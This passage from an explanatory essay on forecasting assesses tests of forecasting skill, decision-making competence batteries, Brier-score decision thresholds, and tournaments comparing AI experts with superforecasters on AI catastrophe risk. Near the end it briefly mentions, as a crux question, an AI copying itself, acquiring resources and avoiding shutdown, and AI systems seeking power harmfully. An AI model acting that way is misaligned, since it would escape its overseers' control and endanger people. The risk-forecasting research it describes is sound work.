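Superforecasters had the highest score on every problem. On the two-team problem, their lead could easily be chance, and picking facts at random would succeed a third of the time. Their lead on the Bayesian problems was large, but among people who got a Bayesian problem wrong, superforecasters were about as far from the correct answer as everyone else. This suggests that more of them knew or applied Bayes' rule, not that they had a better feel for probability. Training can teach a rule, and the regular forecasters had received no training.

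Performance on the different kinds of task did go together, though only loosely. The correlations between consistency, discrimination and coherence ranged from 0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20. Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results into a single score. Its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. They also estimated what these correlations would be if the combined score had no measurement error, using

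$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}}$$

where reliability is how closely the parts of the score agree with each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected figures were 0.73 and 0.84, which led them to suggest that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had supposed.

The uncorrected figures are safer to rely on. Working backward from the corrected ones gives reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5. The formula treats all disagreement between the parts as measurement error, but the parts may disagree because they measure different abilities, which is the question here. Superforecasters, the top 2% in the tournaments, also made up half of the people in the first survey. Comparing such an extreme group with much weaker ones gives a higher correlation than a sample of ordinary forecasters would.

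The study is even less informative about intelligence. Superforecasters score higher than average forecasters on intelligence tests, and Mellers and colleagues didn't adjust the group comparisons for this difference. They cite an earlier correlation of only 0.23 between forecasting accuracy and Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. That shows intelligence and accuracy aren't the same, but not that a separate skill accounts for the remaining differences in accuracy, because effort, knowledge and luck also affect it.

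### A one-hour test of forecasting

A track record is still the best guide to a forecaster's future accuracy, but *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a much quicker alternative. It is a test that takes about an hour and combines reasoning tasks with questions about real events.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the battery of reasoning tasks used to develop a test for identifying good forecasters. The battery includes Raven's matrices and other conventional intelligence tests, along with tasks closer to forecasting. Some of these require sensitivity to base rates, as the mammogram problem does. A simpler one tests for "denominator neglect", which means paying attention to the number of cases but ignoring the total they are drawn from. People choose between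 drawing a ticket from a bowl with 1 winner in 10 and drawing from a bowl with 9 winners in 100. Some choose the second because it has more winning tickets, although the chance of winning is 9% rather than 10%.

Another task tests Bayesian updating over several pieces of evidence. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws four chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Three are red and one is blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it's the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 1 and end at about 5.4 to 1, so the probability is about 84%. A person can go wrong by moving too little or too far from 50%.

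The real questions ask about published statistics. One example in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, asked for the 12-month percentage change in US food prices in May 2024. People answer with five quantiles, much as Cooke's experts give three, so the test measures both their best guess and how well they judge uncertainty. Setti and colleagues make errors comparable across questions by dividing each error by the standard deviation of the statistic's past values. If the standard deviation for food inflation is 3 percentage points, a forecast that is off by 1.5 points has a scaled error of 0.5.

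The researchers first tried the battery on 170 people recruited through Facebook, each of whom answered 15 forecasting questions. About eight months later they gave it to 1,194 people, with 36 forecasting questions. Merkle and colleagues report that overall performance on the reasoning tasks correlated at −0.71 with forecasting error in the small study and about −0.67 in the large one, so people who did better on the tasks tended to make smaller errors. These correlations are far stronger than the 0.1 to 0.3 found for individual tests in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

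Several differences could explain the gap. Merkle and colleagues combined 20 scores, which cancels much of the noise in each. Participants within each study also answered mostly the same questions, whereas the competition's forecasters chose theirs. Finally, extrapolating food prices is closer to a reasoning test than predicting whether a government will fall is, so the high correlation may not hold for forecasts that depend on understanding people or institutions.

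### What 60% and 75% of the variance mean

The test explains more than 60% of the variance in forecasting accuracy according to an early account, and 75% according to the latest abstract. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of more than 0.77 and about 0.87.

Both figures are for the whole test, including its real forecasting questions. In the early account, the reasoning tasks alone explained only about 40%, close to the 45% to 50% implied by Merkle and colleagues' correlations. Much of the test's success therefore comes from using some forecasts to predict the accuracy of others, which makes it partly a short track record. Because of these forecasts, a test that takes an hour can't be fully scored until the events have happened, which in the large study was about a month after the last session.

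The increase from 60% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean the test improved. It is unclear from the abstract which forecasts the 75% refers to, or whether the calculation removes random noise from the accuracy scores, which can raise the figure considerably without making the test any better at identifying good forecasters. According to Setti and colleagues, the researchers planned in advance to use forecasts from the second, fourth and sixth weekly sessions to predict accuracy in the first and seventh. If the 75% comes from that comparison, it shows that skill persists over a few weeks on similar questions, but not that the test explains 75% of the differences in how well people forecast wars or the misuse of AI.

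The 75% includes whatever intelligence explains, because the battery contains intelligence tests, so it isn't the share that a distinct skill explains. A separate finding is more relevant to that question. The abstract reports that specialized abilities, including base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning, still predict accuracy after controlling for conventional measures of general intelligence, but it doesn't give the size of this extra contribution. These abilities overlap a good deal with intelligence. In the small study, the two denominator-neglect tasks each correlated with Raven's matrices at 0.58, and the two Bayesian tasks at 0.45 and 0.48.

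### How well the test picks out the best forecasters

The abstract also reports that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. If 1,000 applicants included 20 superforecasters, an organizer who kept the 250 highest scorers would keep about 13 of the 20, which would raise the proportion of superforecasters from 2% to about 5%.

Some of those 237 might be just as good. The top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters. Either this level of skill is much more common than the title suggests, or the test's questions can't distinguish excellent forecasters from good ones.

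The reasoning tasks do seem better at identifying weak forecasters than at ranking strong ones. Merkle and colleagues use a statistical model in which a person's expected score on a task, as a share of the maximum, is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta+\alpha\theta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average, $\beta$ is how easy the task is, and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1.5, and call people one standard deviation above average good and people two above outstanding. On an easy task with $\beta$ at 1.5, a person one standard deviation below average is expected to score 50%, an average person 82%, a good one 95% and an outstanding one 99%. The task separates weak people from average ones, but a few careless slips could hide the difference between good and outstanding. On a hard task with $\beta$ at −3,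 the average person is expected to score 5%, the good one 18% and the outstanding one 50%. Most tasks in the battery are more like the easy one.

Experts probably vary less in reasoning ability than people recruited on Facebook. If an expert panel's scores vary half as much as those in the large study, the correlation with accuracy would fall from 0.67 to about 0.41, according to the usual formula for a narrower group. The test would then explain 17% of the differences in accuracy instead of 45%. It could still identify a professor who reasons badly about probabilities, but it would be a poor way to choose between two who reason well.

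### Choosing the next task from earlier answers

The whole battery takes about 103 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a busy expert. An adaptive test saves time by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, as some university admissions tests do. If someone has already answered several hard questions correctly, the tester learns little from asking an easy one.

Merkle and colleagues apply this idea to whole tasks instead of single questions. Everyone starts with the task that is most informative about an average person. After each task, the computer estimates the person's ability and chooses the unused task that should be most informative about someone at that level. It can also choose tasks by information per minute. Raven's matrices are very informative but take about 11 minutes, so they come late in this version. Denominator neglect and a test of resisting tempting wrong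 answers come early because they take only two or three minutes each.

A simulation tested this on the stored answers of 146 people from the small study, as if each person were taking the test for the first time. The first task alone, on denominator neglect, had a correlation of more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation stopped rising after about an hour of testing, and the last half hour added almost nothing.

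But the computer chose nearly the same order for everyone, so most of the saving came from dropping slow or uninformative tasks. A fixed short list could do almost as well. Six scores that take about 17 minutes to collect had a correlation of −0.61 with forecasting error, compared with −0.70 for the average of the whole battery. With two more tasks, the correlation was −0.67 and the total time was 38 minutes.

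Calibration on general knowledge was one of the least informative scores, which is surprising because calibration is central to judging risk. This may be partly because the model reduces each person to a single number, so a task that measured something quite separate from the other tasks would also look uninformative. Merkle and colleagues say the assumption of a single ability is surely wrong and could hide tasks that matter for some aspects of forecasting. Their method is useful for predicting accuracy quickly, but it's badly suited to testing whether calibration is a separate skill.

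### Six tests of making decisions

The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, which Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published in 2007, uses six tasks to measure how well people follow principles of rational choice. The figures in the table come from *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), which tested people at age 30 and compared some people's results with their own at 19. Reliability again means how closely a task's questions agree with one another.

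| Task | What people do | Reliability at 30 | Correlation between 19 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Rate the same option when it has, say, a "75% success rate" and a "25% failure rate" | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Decide whether to give up something they have already paid for | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Applying decision rules | Pick the product that a stated rule selects | 0.67 | 0.55 |
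| Under/overconfidence | Mark 34 statements true or false and say how sure they are | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Give probabilities for related events, which should obey the rules of probability | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Recognizing social norms | Estimate how many of their peers think acts such as stealing are sometimes acceptable | 0.57 | 0.29 |

*Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) reproduces a sunk-cost question. Someone has paid $100 in installments toward a $200 ring when a shop across the street starts selling the same ring for $90. The first $100 is lost either way, so the buyer should switch and save $10. One example of a decision rule is to choose the DVD player with the highest average rating across four features, which requires only careful arithmetic.

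Two tasks concern risk judgment directly. The consistency task detects inconsistencies such as thinking a car accident is more likely this year than in the next five years, even though the longer period includes the shorter one. The confidence task compares a person's average stated confidence with the percentage of answers they got right. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right 65% of the time scores 1 − 0.15, or 0.85. This measure of calibration is crude because a person who says 75% for every statement and gets three-quarters right earns a perfect score without distinguishing what they know from what they are guessing.

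People who did well on one task tended to do well on others, but the average correlation between tasks was only about 0.15. Overall scores were more stable in a long-running study of drug abuse that followed children to age 30, including many whose fathers had a substance-use disorder. Parker and colleagues found that the overall scores of the 146 people who took a youth version of the battery at 19 and the adult version at 30 correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability.

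The two tasks closest to risk judgment were the exception, with correlations near zero. Unreliable questions can't fully explain this, particularly for the confidence task, which was the most reliable of the six at age 30. The youth version did differ from the adult one, as its statements covered subjects such as drugs and sexual health and it had only a quarter as many consistency questions. With 146 people, a modest true correlation of up to about 0.2 is also possible for the consistency task. Still, these results are much stronger evidence for a lasting ability to make decisions by the rules than for a lasting ability to judge risk.

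### Life outcomes and the difficulty of ruling out intelligence

The best evidence that the battery measures something useful comes from the Decision Outcome Inventory. In this questionnaire, people report whether they have experienced outcomes that better decisions might have prevented, such as bankruptcy, losing a home to foreclosure, or type 2 diabetes. In the 2007 study, adults who scored higher on the battery reported fewer of these outcomes. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say the relationship remained after controlling for scores on Raven's matrices and a reading test, socioeconomic status, and demographics.

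People report these outcomes themselves, and many have causes other than bad decisions. Someone who grew up poor may be more likely to develop diabetes and may also have had less chance to learn the principles that the battery tests. Controlling for current social status would only partly correct for this. In the 11-year study, scores were related to outcomes such as delinquency and cannabis use. But most of the adult battery's correlations with these and other measures were no longer statistically significant after Parker and colleagues controlled for cognitive ability.

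Even a correlation that remains after such controls may be due to intelligence, because tests measure intelligence imperfectly. Suppose a judgment test is related to life outcomes only through intelligence, and true intelligence correlates at 0.7 with the test and at 0.4 with outcomes. If a researcher controlled for an IQ test with a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the judgment test and outcomes would fall from 0.28 to about 0.08, but not to zero. In a large sample, 0.08 would be statistically significant and might look like evidence of a distinct skill. The same caution applies to the claim that Bayesian reasoning predicts forecasting accuracy beyond general intelligence, especially without a figure for how much it adds.

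*Good judgment*, a skeptical review by Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023), covers a different battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which consists of about 20 tests by the psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues. The battery's total score correlates at about 0.70 with a measure resembling IQ, so intelligence accounts for almost half of the variation in scores. The reviewers conclude that nobody has shown the battery to predict important outcomes beyond IQ.

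Mellers and colleagues, by contrast, cite correlations between intelligence and rational thinking of only 0.20 to 0.35. Both results can be correct, because adding many tasks together cancels their separate errors and leaves what they have in common. If each of 20 tasks correlates with IQ at 0.30 and with each other task at 0.15, their total correlates with IQ at

$$\frac{20\times0.30}{\sqrt{20+20\times19\times0.15}} \approx 0.68$$

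A low correlation between IQ and a single short task is poor evidence that the task measures a separate skill, because the task may just be noisy.

Age differences are some of the better evidence that decision-making involves more than intelligence. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, tends to decline with age. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that older adults did worse than younger ones at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs. They suggest that experience teaches people to worry less about losses. The study compared people from different generations rather than following the same people as they aged, so upbringing could also explain the result. But if the sunk-cost questions tested only fluid intelligence, older people should not have done better on them. This suggests that the battery combines several abilities, some of which people can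 acquire through experience.

Researchers have given the battery to US policy leaders. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people who enjoy thinking hard get higher scores, but this doesn't validate the battery on experts. To validate it, researchers would have to show that leaders with higher scores make better decisions at work, after controlling for intelligence and knowledge of the subject. The evidence on life outcomes comes from the general public, and a good score on questions about choosing a DVD player might not predict how well a safety official chooses between safeguards.

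### When a better estimate changes the decision

A more accurate estimate improves a decision only if it changes the choice. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. As with the $10 billion safety measure described earlier, it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above a threshold, which here is 1%. In general, for a cost $C$ and a loss $L$, the threshold is

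$$p^{*} = \frac{C}{L}$$

If one expert puts the risk at 0.5% and another puts it at 3%, only the second would take the precaution, so it is worth finding out who is right. Two experts who put the risk at 3% and 20% would both take it, although their estimates are much further apart.

For this decision, the Brier score penalizes the harmless error more than the harmful one. Suppose the true risk is 3%. An expert who says 20% leads the organization to the right choice, while one who says 0.5% leads it to accept an expected loss of 3 to avoid a cost of 1. But compared with a forecast of 3%, the 20% estimate worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0289 and the 0.5% estimate worsens it by about 0.0006, so the penalty for the harmless error is about 46 times as large.

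The score makes more sense when many people with different costs rely on the same forecast. Let the loss be 1, the true probability $q$ and the stated probability $p$. Anyone whose precaution costs an amount $c$ between $p$ and $q$ will make the wrong choice, and on average this will cost them the difference between $c$ and $q$. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average cost of the forecaster's error is

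$$\left|\int_q^p (c-q)\,dc\right| = \frac{(p-q)^2}{2}$$

This is exactly half of the Brier score's penalty for the error. A forecaster with a better expected Brier score therefore leads to better decisions on average, if people face cheap and expensive precautions equally often. But precautions against a catastrophe usually cost a small fraction of the possible loss, so most of the thresholds that matter are near zero, where the Brier score is least sensitive.

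An organization with a threshold of 1% should therefore test whether its experts can distinguish risks of 0.5% from risks of 3%. This is feasible for risks with many similar cases. By the same calculation as for Iris and Jonas, about 118 independent cases in a row in which the event didn't occur would favor 0.5% over 3% by 20 to 1. Questions with answers between 10% and 90%, like most of those in the tournaments, would show little about how an expert handles such small probabilities.

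Errors about severity can matter just as much. If the loss is 100 but an expert puts it at 50, the threshold appears to be 2% instead of 1%, and the organization would wrongly reject the precaution when the risk is 1.5%. The threshold also rises to 2% if the loss is 100 but the precaution only halves the risk, so someone has to judge how well the precaution works too. The forecasting questions in Himmelstein and colleagues' test are about quantities, but those are ordinary statistics such as food prices, not the damage from a rare disaster.

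People may choose badly even with accurate estimates of all these quantities. An official who accepts that the risk is 3% might reject the precaution because a briefing describes the system as "97% safe", or because the agency has already spent heavily on a safeguard that doesn't work. The decision-making battery tests for both mistakes, but forecasting tournaments don't, because forecasters never have to act on their probabilities. The medical problems that Mellers and colleagues used come a little closer to testing decisions. Superforecasters were better than undergraduates at declining a useless scan, but not clearly better than regular forecasters.

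In a direct test, each expert would give a probability and make a choice in the same case, knowing the cost of a precaution and the loss it would prevent. Suppose the precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. If an expert estimates the risk at 3% and declines the precaution, the choice contradicts the estimate, unless the expert has a reason that the stated costs leave out. If the estimate is 0.5%, declining is consistent with it, and only a record of similar cases can show whether the estimate was too low.

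## Whether AI experts or generalist forecasters judge AI risk better

AI experts know more about AI than superforecasters do, but superforecasters have better track records on other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to both groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, which give a first indication of who was more accurate about AI, though none of these questions was about an AI catastrophe.

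### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. In a summary of the AI results written with the institute, Rose Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since the summary's table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts specialized in different risks, and only about 30 answered as AI experts. The AI experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

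Participants made their forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts on questions due by 2030, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. It couldn't wait for the answers to longer-range questions, so for those it rewarded participants who predicted each other's forecasts well.

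The table shows each group's median forecast. Catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
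| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI. Neither group's smallest estimates are very reliable. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so all these figures could be too high or too low.

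One possible reason for the gap is that experts expect advanced AI sooner. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labor, or to transform the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap remained under this assumption, since the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

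The two groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, so that decision wouldn't have depended on which group was right about the probability.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual results of four tests of AI.

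| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters more so than experts. The experts' typical forecast for when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

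The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, one could multiply these ratios, as in the earlier example of Iris and Jonas, and the record would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast large language models improved, so they may provide little more evidence than a single result, which would favor the experts by about 3 to 1.

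Across all 38 questions, however, the institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. The most accurate group beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The four AI tests made up about a tenth of the questions, and superforecasters came closer on some of the others. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

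Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. That made their forecasts less accurate on AI, which changed quickly, and more accurate on climate technology, which did not. The results may therefore reflect how fast each group expects technology to change more than how skilled it is. If so, deciding which group to trust on a new question requires first judging whether that field will change quickly, which is often what the forecast was supposed to establish.

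Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. This doesn't make them a good way to judge the risk of catastrophe, since always predicting no change would score well until the first one happened.

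The participants did have some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Combining the participants' forecasts also helped. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Combining forecasts can't remove an error that most people share, so it offered little protection against underestimating AI.

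### Short-run accuracy and long-run estimates

The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to side with the participants who gave low estimates of extinction or with those who gave high ones. A government that kept only the most accurate quarter of the participants would end up with about the same range of opinion that it started with.

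In this tournament, people who were better at short-range forecasts did not tend to be less worried. This undermines a common argument for the lower estimates, that superforecasters should be trusted more because they are better forecasters. But the sample is too small to exclude a modest relationship. A true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected among 169 people, as would one of 0.3 among 30 AI experts. The accuracy scores are also noisy because they are based on only 38 questions, and a good track record requires about 100. If the scores had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.19.

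Accuracy on hydrogen prices and bioweapons may also be a poor measure of skill at judging AI risk. Accuracy on AI questions alone would be more relevant, and the group that did better on those was also more worried. But this is one comparison between two groups that differ in training, social circle and much else, and four closely related questions can't show which individuals were better. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that good short-range forecasters shared an opinion about extinction, not that the opinion was right.

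### Where expertise helped over 25 years

Hardly anyone has checked forecasts made decades ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did so in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, using questions that Tetlock had put to specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. Experts were participants who had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their profession.

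Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Everyone became less accurate over longer periods, and accuracy fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. A specialist in proliferation could use lasting knowledge, such as what a country needs to enrich uranium. Signs that a state is about to break up may be less reliable.

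The result also depended on how a few events turned out. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that the study had small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a flawed probability scale, and gave people little time to think. They had treated these questions as a side project because few people expected to find any skill in forecasts made 25 years ahead.

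By analogy, the experts' better results on the four AI tests are some reason to prefer their longer-range forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but a much weaker reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, whereas the researchers chose events with known causes that had happened often enough to study, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years.

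The study also examined whether people add up risk correctly over time. If an event has the same chance $f$ of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war compounds to 63.4% over a century. Averaging the yearly risks instead gives 1%, and adding them gives 100%. An expert who takes either shortcut can give a badly wrong long-range estimate despite knowing a great deal about the danger.

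### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Intersubjective scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts, so it can be done before the outcome is known. The tournament used a version called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher when those predictions were more accurate.

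Suppose the score is the squared difference between a person's prediction $m$ and the group's median $M$, with lower scores being better. The expected score is

$$E[(m-M)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(M) + (m-E[M])^2$$

The best prediction is therefore whatever a forecaster expects the median to be. The true probability isn't in the formula, so it matters only if forecasters expect the others to get close to it. The method relies on this expectation. If two groups of good forecasters can't communicate and each knows that the other is trying to be accurate, the answer that the evidence supports is an obvious one for both to choose.

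People could cheat at reciprocal scoring by agreeing on a number in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the inventors' remedy of using several mostly anonymous teams. It also describes their experiment on questions with checkable answers, such as vaccination numbers, commodity prices and the weather. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under the Brier score, and unscored forecasters did worse.

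Evidence also suggests that intersubjective scores can identify skilled individuals. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) had all participants forecast the same events at the same times. They found that scores based on similarity to other forecasters, available as soon as the forecasts were in, were valid and reliable measures of skill. Small groups chosen by these scores, and sometimes single forecasters, came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. Scoring people on their predictions of others' beliefs also worked.

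In the tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, 16 people, had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If predicting other people's forecasts well is a sign of good judgment, these results are evidence for the lower estimates.

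That inference is weak, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was just five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they predicted other superforecasters better, while both groups predicted experts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have scored higher because they were familiar with one another's thinking.

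A group can also agree on something false. Someone who knew in 2022 that superforecasters thought an early Olympiad gold medal very unlikely would have done well under reciprocal scoring without learning anything about AI. Reciprocal scoring lets people state a dissenting view separately from their prediction of the majority's, but it doesn't reward them for getting their own view right. Rewarding similarity to the group is worse for a lone forecaster who is right, because it penalizes the dissenting forecast itself.

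*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposed using reciprocal scoring on such questions, acknowledged that the gains in knowledge might be modest and limited to one to five years ahead, but argued that even these could save an enormous number of lives. The experiments support the hope for modest, short-term gains, since they tested the method on events that people could soon check, where a skilled crowd is usually close to the truth, but no experiment has shown that the method works for questions about extinction.

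Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, use people's predictions of others' views as evidence of bias. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Their long-range forecasts were also unusually extreme, but their short-range ones were not. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their opinion, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a result. The difference between the short-range and long-range forecasts also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people, since someone who believes this should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the rest of the century.

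### Two months of structured argument

The tournament's designers had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not reach one for most of the risks. Its author, Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before the tournament and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

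*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI, several of whom had strong forecasting records.

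The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
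|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The typical skeptic's estimate changed by 0.02 percentage points after eighty hours of study and debate.

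Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's own account noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's summary of its position, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is serious because someone who thinks disaster requires a long chain of events will give it a much lower probability than someone who thinks avoiding disaster requires one.

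The participants also looked for "cruxes", nearer-term questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer should reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

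Such reductions are small for a logical reason. People who reason consistently can't expect evidence to raise or lower their own estimate on average, because they would already have changed it. Two such people can therefore expect a finding to bring their estimates closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives the METR finding a 50% chance. They would move to 32% if it came and 18% if it didn't. A skeptic at 0.1% gives it a 1% chance, and would move to 1% if it came and about 0.09% if it didn't. The skeptic expects the gap to shrink by about 7 percentage points, but the concerned person expects it to shrink by less than half a point.

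The concerned participants most wanted to know whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while skeptics were more interested in questions about new lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would learn a lot from whether people they respected changed their minds. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague may be responding to important new evidence. But a field could also keep an opinion for years because everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

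The concerned participants and the skeptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, but the median skeptic didn't expect this until 2450. Skeptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived.

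The groups nearly agreed when the question covered the next thousand years and included harms short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being. Concerned participants gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and skeptics gave 30%. Karger told Rodriguez that the two sides strongly disagree about when AI becomes dangerous, and the difference between 2045 and 2450 supports him. But a constant yearly risk that reaches 30% over a thousand years would reach about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the skeptics' figure for existential catastrophe. The skeptics might expect the danger to come later or to be less than existential, and their answers don't show which.

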